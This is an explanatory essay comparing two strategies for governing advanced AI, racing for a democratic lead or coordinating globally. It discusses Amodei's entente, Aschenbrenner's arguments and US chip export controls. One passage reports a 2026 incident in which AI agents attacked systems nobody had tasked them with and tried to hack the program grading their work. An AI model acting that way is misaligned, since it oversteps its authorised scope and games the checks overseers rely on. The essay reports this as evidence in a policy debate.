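# Democratic leadership or global coordination: two approaches to governing advanced AI

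## What are the two frameworks, and where do they disagree?

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, are building AI systems that may soon outdo people at nearly all mental work. Governments disagree about how to handle these systems, and two approaches dominate the debate. Supporters of the *democratic-lead approach* want democracies to develop the most powerful AI first and stay ahead of authoritarian states, above all China. Supporters of the *global-coordination approach* want rival states, including China, to agree on common limits or joint control.

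Supporters of a democratic lead believe that someone will build very powerful AI whatever any one country decides, and that whoever does so first will gain an economic and military advantage. An autocracy that got there first could watch its citizens constantly and coerce its neighbours. Supporters therefore want democracies to build fast, keep the best chips from their rivals, and write the rules from a position of strength. Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, offered one of the best-known versions of this idea in 2024. Under his "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would take the lead and share the benefits with states that join. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast coming changes*, he wrote in January 2026 that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

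Supporters of coordination start from the risk that a company in any country could lose control of a system far more capable than its makers, with consequences for the whole world. Racing makes this more likely because each side cuts back on testing for fear that the other will. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, name three dangers in a race: that the rival wins it, that it sets off a war, and that humanity loses control of AI altogether. They want the United States to put safety first, both on its own and through cooperation. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) more modestly proposes talks in which Washington and Beijing would define urgent safety concerns and share research. Other supporters have drafted full treaties.

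Actual positions don't divide this neatly. The US administration wants a lead for America rather than for democracies in general, and its site *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes a race that the country intends to win. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) now asks companies to slow the growth of AI's abilities, and calls for coordination among democracies and then, as far as possible, with authoritarian governments. His company, Anthropic, sells advanced AI, so his views on who should build it and how fast also bear on its business.

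### Why AI raises the question

Governments built the first nuclear weapons themselves and could decide in secret how many to make, whereas the most capable AI comes from private companies with customers and investors to satisfy. A government that wants to speed these companies up or slow them down must use laws, contracts, subsidies and permits, and it has no such control over the other country's companies.

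Those companies depend on advanced chips, which few suppliers can provide. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them, mainly in Taiwan. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Taiwan's disputed status already raises fears of a war between China and the United States, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make those fears worse. Each camp sees a use for the narrow supply chain. A country that controls one of its links can deny chips to a rival, and treaty inspectors could in principle count the chips.

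The commercial and military uses of AI also overlap. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software can find them in an enemy's, so a state cannot easily limit one ability without limiting the other. American policy openly links the two uses. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a June directive about AI in national security lists duties for military commanders a few lines above a section on "American AI dominance" that covers innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy.

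How hard Washington intends to push is debatable. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads that directive and an executive order from the same week as a turn towards caution, after the administration had left companies fairly free to act as they chose. Yet the order itself, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by attributing America's lead to its refusal to burden the industry with regulation.

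| Actor | What it controls | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Law over most leading developers; exports of the best chips | Seeks an American lead; Klare sees more caution since June 2026 |
| Chinese government | Law over the closest rival developers | Not yet bent on racing to superintelligence, in the view of Rendall and colleagues |
| Leading companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the US; DeepSeek and Alibaba in China) | The models themselves | Divided, and all with money at stake in the rules |
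| United Nations | A forum for nearly every state; no models or chips | A possible home for global rules, with little power to enforce them |
| Middle powers (such as Canada, India and most EU members) | Markets, domestic law and, in a few cases, a link in the chip supply chain | No leading developer of their own; exposed to what the two big powers decide |

### The basic terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the label moves to new models every few months. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters (the numbers set during training) anyone may download and run, so its developer cannot recall it after release. In the 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan estimate that the best open-weight models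 are only months behind the best closed ones.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. It equals the number of chips, times the useful operations each performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds. For example, ten thousand chips each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second for 10⁷ seconds, or about four months, perform 10²⁶ operations. People who draft limits on AI like this measure because large stocks of chips are hard to hide. It is a rough guide to what a model can do, since better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same compute.

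*Recursive self-improvement* is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that this had begun across the industry, including at his own company, and was the main reason progress had sped up drastically since the summer.

*Superintelligence* has the least settled meaning of these terms. Researchers generally use it for AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work, though some reserve it for a system that surpasses all of humanity combined. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a step below and would do most mental tasks at least as well as the most competent people. In September 2026 President Trump added to the confusion with an order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order also gave his science adviser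 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies still say "AI". So an American official who promises to win the race for super intelligence may mean a system beyond all human ability or may just mean more data centres and better chatbots.

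### Where the two sides part

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts the public statements of prominent experts into three groups. Holders of the *dominance doctrine* expect the first actor with superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Holders of the *extinction doctrine* expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence and to die out or lose its power for good. Holders of the *replacement doctrine* expect AI to take over many human tasks but leave the basic order of states and economies in place.

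The dominance and extinction doctrines both rest on the premise that superintelligence is possible, may arrive within years, and would overturn world politics. They differ on whether the people who build it could keep it under control. If they could, getting there first is worth a great deal, but if they couldn't, the winner loses along with everyone else. The doctrines only loosely match the two policies, though. Someone who believes in dominance but doubts that their own country will win has a good reason to want a treaty. The doctrines also classify arguments better than people, since one person can fit several. Amadori and colleagues concede this, and they cite Amodei under all three.

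The two camps have fairly similar views on how powerful AI will become and how soon. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, whose combined estimate gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and they note that many now expect this within a decade. But the two arguments depend to different degrees on how fast AI improves. The argument for a decisive lead depends on a sudden jump in ability, because slow progress would give rivals time to copy every step. Loss of control could also happen gradually, as armies and firms hand decisions to AI for fear that less hesitant competitors will get ahead.

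So far, people have had to rely on judgement to decide whether a hostile state or an uncontrolled machine is the greater danger. Amadori and colleagues collected some published estimates of the odds of catastrophe. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field and a prominent sceptic, said 0%; Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him, said 50%; Amodei said 10 to 25%, including deliberate misuse. None of these estimates is based on measurement, and they vary enough to support almost any policy. An incident in 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has since given people more concrete evidence to argue about. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved just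 as badly could take over the whole internet. In the same essay, he still warns that not building the technology could place it in authoritarian hands. Much of the dispute is about which fear should take priority when the two conflict.

The camps disagree more sharply about trust. Supporters of a lead doubt that China would keep a promise to hold back, while supporters of an agreement answer that trust matters little if cheating can be detected. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", and that current methods of judging its abilities are often wrong. Their concern is that rivals who misjudge each other's strength may stumble into war, but the same difficulty weakens the case for a treaty. They also suggest that advanced AI might itself help to monitor arms control. Kapoor and Narayanan are more pessimistic in their Knight First Amendment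 Institute essay. They argue that the nuclear regime could work because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas the core techniques of AI are widely known. Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium, but it would take technical evidence to establish how close.

The remaining question is whether a lead can last. Suppose that two developers both double the ability of their systems every six months, and that one runs three months behind the other. The gap in ability keeps growing, but the follower stays exactly three months behind. The lead becomes permanent only if being ahead makes the leader grow faster than the follower, or if the leader uses those three months to do something the follower cannot undo.

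Believers in dominance, as Amadori and colleagues describe them, expect that once AI does the research, the developer with the better AI will also improve it faster, and can then turn the result into weapons that disarm a rival cheaply. They quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of "mere months" could prove decisive. Rendall and colleagues, by contrast, point to analysts who expect spies to erase any advantage, and to the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that a nuclear power could protect its deterrent with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to beat. Kapoor and Narayanan add that rival states can match frontier abilities within months, though even that short a lead could be enough if Aschenbrenner is right.

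### AI as ordinary technology

The third group thinks this argument starts from the wrong premise. The fullest statement of their view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. The essay counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean trivial. It claims that such inventions take decades to change the world, because a new method must first become a product, and then people and organisations must rearrange their work around it.

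Electricity is their main example. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors hardly showed in the productivity statistics. The gains came only after factory owners redesigned their buildings around the production line. Their figures for AI looked similar at the time. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it took up at most 3.5% of working hours. Their argument is about how a technology spreads through society, so faster invention alone does not refute it. They say it would hold even if progress in AI methods sped up without limit.

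They also reject superintelligence as a concept. They focus instead on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which people have always gained through tools. They therefore compare AI systems with people who use AI, and expect the systems to do better in few areas of real life. In their view, companies and regulators can keep control with familiar means such as audits, monitoring, and automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading on a stock exchange in a crash.

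If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, both policies are much less useful. A lead of a few months in building models is worth little when the benefits depend on decades of adoption. Strict global limits would do harm, because they would concentrate a useful technology in a few hands and collapse once somebody found a cheaper way to train models. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer what they call resilience: better defences for hospitals, power grids and software, and closer checks on orders for synthetic DNA, so that society can absorb misuse wherever it comes from. They admit that this is also a gamble. Making AI widely available helps if the technology is ordinary, but could release an uncontrollable system if it is not. They doubt that a compromise between the two outlooks would work.

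Two gaps limit what Kapoor and Narayanan's view can contribute to a dispute between states. The first is that slow adoption does not protect against attackers, who can do damage without first reorganising a company. They accept this in their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay and rest that part of their case on whether defenders or attackers gain more from AI. The larger gap is military AI, because military advantage is the main thing that Washington and Beijing fear from each other. In 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan compared AI with nuclear power, which set off no arms race between countries, and granted that nuclear weapons did. They left military AI out of their analysis, saying that it involves classified abilities and needs deeper study.

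## Why do some argue that democracies must lead?

Most of the best-known advocates of a democratic lead build AI for a living, or used to. They have set out their case in a handful of essays since 2024. They don't all stress the same dangers, but they rely on the same six premises:

1. AI that outdoes the best humans at nearly all mental work is probably only a few years away.
2. Whoever has it will gain decisive military and economic power over everyone who doesn't.
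3. Somebody will build it, whatever any one company or country decides.
4. An authoritarian lead would be worse than a democratic one, and very hard to reverse.
5. Democracies can get a lead and keep it for long enough to matter.
6. They can turn the lead to general benefit, even for the countries they beat.

The conclusion depends on all six premises. If nobody else were going to build such systems, for example, democracies could hold back. Racing for a lead that could not last would bring the dangers of haste and little benefit.

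### The main texts

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the argument most plainly in *Who will control the future of AI?* (2024), a Washington Post column. He wrote that either the United States and its allies would spread the benefits of AI or authoritarian states would use it to cement their power, and that "there is no third option". He asked for better security at AI companies, far more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international bodies to set norms. He wanted to keep talking to China about those norms. He also suggested a fund to help countries build computing capacity if they accepted "democratic AI protocols".

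Altman largely took the power of the technology for granted. Leopold Aschenbrenner had tried to demonstrate it a month earlier in his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), he uses the Gulf War of 1991 as his example. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet an American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks and at least 20,000 people. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in sensors, guided weapons and aircraft. He then supposes that superintelligent researchers could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. At ten years of progress per year, a state two or three years ahead would have the coalition's advantage over Iraq.

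By the same arithmetic, a three-month lead would be worth about two and a half years of ordinary military progress, which is useful but not as decisive as the advantage in the Gulf War. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could still be enough if AI improves itself very quickly. Amodei assumes even faster progress. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he wrote that a country three years behind could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War. That is a gap of at least 450 years, or at least 150 years of progress for each year of lead. Weapons changed slowly in some of those centuries, so the two estimates are closer than they look, but neither man derives his estimate from data.

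Nuclear weapons are the obvious obstacle to domination of this kind. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome them: better sensors would find submarines, tiny drones would sabotage launchers, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile. Amodei is less certain, but in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he worries that AI might find the submarines, manipulate the people who run the weapons or blind the satellites that warn of an attack. A country might also fall to surveillance and propaganda without a nuclear response ever making sense. He concedes that none of this may be feasible but thinks the stakes are too high to count on that. His argument is easier to defend than Aschenbrenner's because it requires only a modest chance that deterrence would fail, but it also gives China the same reason to fear an American lead.

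Amodei and Aschenbrenner both think an authoritarian lead in AI would be unusually hard to undo. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and informers, who sometimes refuse orders or change sides, and obedient machines would remove that check. Amodei adds that a balance of power between states armed with AI wouldn't help people inside the autocracies, since each regime could still crush its own population. Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know what the right values are and isn't just assuming that his side's are better, so he wants to protect societies that can correct their mistakes.

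A lead would also give a country time for safety work. Aschenbrenner imagines a six-month delay, at the moment of fastest progress, to make sure that people can control the new systems. A country could delay that long and stay ahead if its lead were two years, but not if it were two months. Amodei likewise describes a buffer that democracies could "spend" on building more carefully. The argument holds only if the leader actually uses its lead to slow down.

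### How the entente would work

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) proposed a strategy in response to these worries. Most of the essay is hopeful about what AI could do for medicine and economic growth, but Amodei saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace. If anything, he thought, better propaganda and surveillance would help autocrats. Democracies would therefore have to influence the outcome themselves. His best guess at how to do so was the entente, a name he took from a RAND paper then in preparation.

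A coalition of democracies would first secure the supply chain for AI, build quickly, and keep chips and chip-making machines from its adversaries. It would use its AI to gain "robust military superiority" as a threat, and offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that gave other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more states accepted, the holdouts would have fewer allies and face a stronger coalition, until even the worst adversaries would be better off giving up the competition. He calls the result an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies had the upper hand.

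The threat and the offer both give a rival reason to join, but only if it believes them. If China gave up its own frontier AI, it would have little power to make the coalition keep its promises, and Amodei doesn't explain what would reassure China. Its leaders would also have a more personal objection, because the coalition's declared aim is to promote democracy and they could lose power by accepting the deal.

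Amodei's June 2026 essay has a more detailed coalition that asks for somewhat less. Members would:

- share chips and chip-making equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries;
- coordinate rules on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks;
- spread the benefits of AI, for instance by aligning their approval of new drugs;
- defend each other with AI-powered drones, cyberdefences and intelligence;
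- renounce AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it;
- cooperate on economic support if AI destroys jobs.

Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and then admit less aligned states that were prepared to meet its standards. A government that fell short of full democracy might therefore qualify if it gave up the worst uses of AI. The Chinese Communist Party seems unlikely to accept even that, given how much it already relies on surveillance. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join, but he expects the coalition to contain and outcompete any repressive regimes that don't.

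### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic, Amodei's company, put dates and numbers on the argument in *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026. It cites estimates that the best American models were then at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Anthropic thinks the gap would be wider if Chinese companies couldn't smuggle chips, rent computing power abroad or train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. If the United States and its allies stopped these practices, they might "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. The paper describes two possible futures, depending on whether they do.

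| In 2028 | Democracies are well ahead | China is neck and neck |
|---|---|---|
| US policy since 2026 | Tighter chip controls and action against distillation | Loopholes stay open, or Washington loosens the controls |
| Best models | American models lead by 12 to 24 months, and the gap is growing | American models lead by only a few months |
| Use at home | AI drives rapid growth in democracies | China puts slightly weaker models to work faster |
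| World market | Chinese firms compete only in a few autocracies | Cheap Chinese models and data centres spread, especially in poorer countries |
| Cybersecurity | Defenders in democracies fix flaws and keep Chinese hackers out | Chinese military hackers get into infrastructure in most countries |
| Dealings with Beijing | Washington has leverage to seek cooperation on AI safety | Authoritarian governments help to write the rules |

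In the second future, American models are still a few months ahead, yet democracies "enjoy no security advantages over China in AI". When Anthropic published the paper, it said the United States had roughly this lead. By Anthropic's own account, a lead of this size is worth very little unless the leader also puts its models to use faster. If so, Aschenbrenner's suggestion that a few months could settle everything looks doubtful, at least until AI speeds up research much more than it had by May.

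Anthropic's choice of scenarios also favours its conclusion. Neither scenario includes an AI system escaping its makers' control, or rivals agreeing on limits before one of them is far ahead. The comparison therefore can't show that a lead is better than an early agreement. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the newsletter ChinAI, accuses the company of holding its beliefs about China like a religious creed and ignoring evidence against them. That seems too harsh, since Anthropic's paper addresses some counterarguments, such as the worry that chip controls push China to build its own industry.

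### From essays to American policy

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a blunter version of this argument to Congress, which had created it in 2000 to study trade with China and its effects on national security. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The commission wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give AI supplies its top priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. All 12 commissioners approved the report.

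Neither of the two steps listed under the recommendation concerns safety, and the target is unclear. The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive domain, but added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second standard is much higher, so a crash programme could meet the first and still fall far short of the power that Aschenbrenner describes.

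The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, covers innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security abroad. In its paper, Anthropic praises the plan's focus on "promoting the export of the American AI technology stack", meaning the chips, models and software that work together. Selling that stack widely would tie other countries to American suppliers as customers, but this is less than the shared benefits and mutual defence that Amodei offers to members of his coalition.

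Supporters of a democratic lead often end up arguing for an American one. Aschenbrenner's chapter title refers to the free world, but a few paragraphs in he writes that "the United States must win". Anthropic says that democracies must lead, then places every leading company in its good scenario in the United States. The argument about repression supports a lead for democracies in general, and supports American leadership only if one also assumes that America will stay democratic and share what it gains.

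The difference also matters for practical reasons. RAND's *Japan Is a Critical Partner for U.S. in AI Competition with China* points out that America's allies hold links in the chip supply chain, can admit or refuse AI products in their own markets, and can help set technical standards. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) accordingly urged Washington to work with allies to secure a "democratic advantage". Altman warned in February 2026 against concentrating advanced AI in a single company or nation, according to Business Today's *AI for all* (2026). But even Amodei's coalition would share chips and intelligence without giving its members joint control of the leading models. The main decisions would probably stay with a few American companies and the government that regulates them.

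### Who gains from the argument

Those companies have a lot to gain if governments accept the case for a lead. In his column, Altman asked for public help with data centres and power plants, which OpenAI needs. Anthropic used its paper to ask for tighter limits on its Chinese competitors and for help in selling American AI abroad. Lawfare reported that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis when he published it. Jacob Helberg, one of the 12 commissioners behind the Manhattan Project proposal, was also an adviser to the head of the software company Palantir.

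Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a wider campaign. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, addressed an open letter to the new president headed "America Must Win the AI War". The race is also a convenient argument for people who don't want rules. The investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI in an essay that opposed safety regulation.

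None of this makes the argument wrong, and its supporters don't always argue for their own interests. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei lists AI companies among the groups that might abuse AI to seize power. In June 2026 he called for compulsory outside testing and for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, including Anthropic's. His support for chip controls is weaker evidence of good faith, because the controls hold back Anthropic's competitors and do little harm to Anthropic. Some of the figures cited in the debate also need to be treated with care, because they come from companies with a stake in it. Anthropic is one of the companies that say Chinese developers copy their models, and it would benefit if Washington stopped them.

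### Testing the premises

The premise that powerful AI is near looks stronger than it did in 2024. In January 2026, Amodei thought AI might build its own successors within a year or two, and by September he thought recursive self-improvement was under way. That April, Anthropic gave selected partners a model called Mythos Preview, which could find software flaws and combine them into attacks without human help. With its help, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

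The claim that somebody will build advanced AI anyway is harder to judge. Amodei argues that the recipe is simple, and that authoritarian states would carry on if every company in the democracies stopped. But he also calls chips and chip-making tools the greatest bottleneck, and believes China is several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity. If that's true, a pause in the democracies wouldn't give China the technology at once. He replies that a delay of more than a few years is impossible, because China will eventually build its own chips. So even if somebody will build advanced AI within ten years, the democracies may still have a choice about the next two or three.

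An authoritarian lead in AI would be dangerous. Democracies could protect other countries from Chinese pressure by staying ahead, but that wouldn't necessarily reduce repression inside China. A government doesn't need the world's best model to read its citizens' messages. Anthropic itself lists ways Beijing already uses AI for censorship and surveillance, with models that trail America's. To limit this repression, the coalition would have to keep capable AI out of Beijing's hands altogether or persuade Beijing to stop using AI this way.

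Supporters of this argument disagree about what decides whether democracies can hold a lead. Aschenbrenner expected in 2024 that China could make good enough chips, that electricity and construction would be the real limits, and that spies would steal America's best methods unless companies tightened their security. Anthropic thinks chips matter most, citing an analysis in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Either way, keeping the lead takes steady political effort over several years. Dubach finds in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Aschenbrenner predicted computing and energy trends better than he predicted politics. Aschenbrenner expected Washington to put security first, but it has signed commercial deals and loosened export controls.

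### A lead in what?

Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, raised a more basic objection in *The Race to What?* (September 2026). *The Race to What?* responds to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which says that Chinese projects with a lead could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei leaves out most of the steps by which a better model would lead to the conquest of a country.

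Different countries may lead in benchmark scores, cyberattack, cyberdefence, robotics, factory automation and the spread of AI through schools and hospitals. A company with the best model in September may lose that place in October. Bauschard would count a gap in ability as a lead only if it changes what one side can do to the other. China would have such a lead if it could attack American weapons and power grids in ways that American systems couldn't detect, stop or recover from, regardless of the rankings. Military power also needs minerals, factories, energy, engineers and supply lines, which a high test score doesn't provide.

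Amodei and his allies have made the points needed for a good reply, but they haven't set it out in one place. Anthropic's paper splits the competition into four fronts: the ability of the best models, their use at home, their sale abroad, and political stability during the economic upheaval. It ranks the first as the most important because better models speed up every other technology, including the next models. A lead in AI research therefore matters more than a lead in any one application. The quickest way to turn that lead into power over a rival is cyberattack, since software can do damage without new factories. Amodei argues that the rival's countermeasures won't help much unless it has AI of comparable strength to run them. Aschenbrenner adds that AI will solve robotics, robots will build more robots, and the leader's industry will outgrow everyone else's.

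This is a fairly good reply to Bauschard on cyberattack but a weaker one on drones, the example Amodei chose. China is strong in what a robot army would require. Aschenbrenner himself notes that in the decade before 2024 the country added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. Robots that build robots might overcome this advantage, but existing factories would have to make the first ones, which would give the follower time to catch up. Amodei made a related point in a footnote to his 2024 essay. He expected AI to help build better AI, but thought the effect on science would be smaller than people imagine because other bottlenecks would then limit progress.

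Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that advanced AI may escape its makers' control while assuming that it will obey Beijing once China has it. This is a little unfair, since Amodei says that the Chinese projects would run this risk and could dominate democracies *even if* they avoided it. But the question of whether developers can control their AI applies just as much to an American lead. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, had already argued in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the entente is against America's own security interests.

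Even with a large lead and an AI system that obeys it, the winner must still decide what to do about its rival. An essay in Lawfare argues that a lasting military victory would mean conquering the rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation until it submits for good. Amodei's bargain is meant to spare the coalition that choice by making surrender attractive. But Beijing would see the coalition's strength growing long before the offer became irresistible, and the more convincing the case for a decisive lead became, the more reason it would have to act before anyone gained one. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics which warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the lead became permanent. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting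 Stability* that an all-out race itself endangers the United States if states expect the first to reach AGI to keep an overwhelming advantage.

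## How is a lead kept, and how well have the tools worked?

A country can stay ahead in AI by improving its own models faster or by slowing its rival down. American companies pay for most of the improvement, so the government has worked mainly on slowing China. Its main tool is control over chips, which are physical and which few companies can make. It has had more trouble controlling anything that travels over a network, such as rented computing power and AI models' answers.

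### How chip controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. It rates each chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillions of operations the chip can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200, for example, does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Sellers need a licence to sell China any chip above BIS's limit.

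BIS also looks at who owns the buyer. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply controlled chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips go to another country, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the controls by opening a subsidiary in Malaysia. The rules also cover many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, so Washington can restrict the supply of chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

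Officials then judge the application. Under a "presumption of denial" they refuse nearly all applications, while under "case-by-case review" a seller who meets certain conditions has a real chance of approval. BIS can open or close a market by moving a chip from one standard to the other, without a new law.

### From the 2022 rules to the H200

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the latest rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the controls as growing "in fits and starts" since October 2022. In 2023, BIS adjusted its performance limits and required sellers to report sales of some chips just below them, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers and controlled the export of some models' weights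 (their trained parameters). That May, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. It didn't formally withdraw most of the rule until November 2026, and in the meantime exporters weren't sure which parts still applied.

In December 2025, President Trump decided to let China buy the H200. This was no longer Nvidia's best chip, and sales of the newer Blackwell line remained banned. A BIS rule that took effect on January 15, 2026 moved the H200 and similar chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review, as the law firm Baker McKenzie reports. To qualify, a chip needs a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The seller must also meet several conditions:

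- The computing power it exports under the rule may not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.
- An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States.
- The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the seller must give BIS a list of remote users in China and seven other places.
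- The chips may not go to military users.

By May 11, 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, about a quarter of what the companies had requested. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that this included 75,000 for Alibaba and 150,000 for Tencent, although the Pentagon has linked both to the Chinese military. Hardly any of the chips arrived. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, telling Congress in July that the quantity was "trivial". In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

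Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders" from Chinese companies that were trying to build their own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A Chinese account, Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), partly attributes the weak demand to American conditions. Washington wanted a share of the revenue, and buyers worried that someone might tamper with chips that passed through American laboratories. The two explanations fit together well, since unattractive terms make domestic chips more appealing. Bessent also had a reason to stress weak demand, because he was arguing that Washington needed no further limits.

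### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese developers got American chips in other ways. According to Anthropic, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Investigators also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power, of illegally sending Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

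Renting chips was simpler than smuggling them, because the controls applied to shipping a chip, not to using one over the internet. A company in Malaysia could buy Nvidia's best chips and rent them to a Chinese developer that wasn't allowed to own them. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their leading models this way in Southeast Asia.

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop this. Suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, the computing power of about 760 H200s. The limit covers the combined total of data centres that share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a large customer between linked buildings. It also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers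 after buying the chips. Centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

Data centres abroad can hold Blackwell chips, which no Chinese company may buy. This helps explain why the new limit seems strict even though Alibaba has permission to buy 75,000 H200s outright. BIS (2026) presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments. It also credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which is awkward for the Commerce Department because Bessent had just accused it of acting too late on Megaspeed.

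How well the chip curbs work now depends largely on what suppliers know about their customers, and a shell company can hide who is renting the chips. Still, unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to these chips.

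### Copying the models

A developer that is short of chips can save work by distilling a stronger model. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models for this purpose. Distillation still takes a fair amount of computing power, so tighter chip controls would also limit it.

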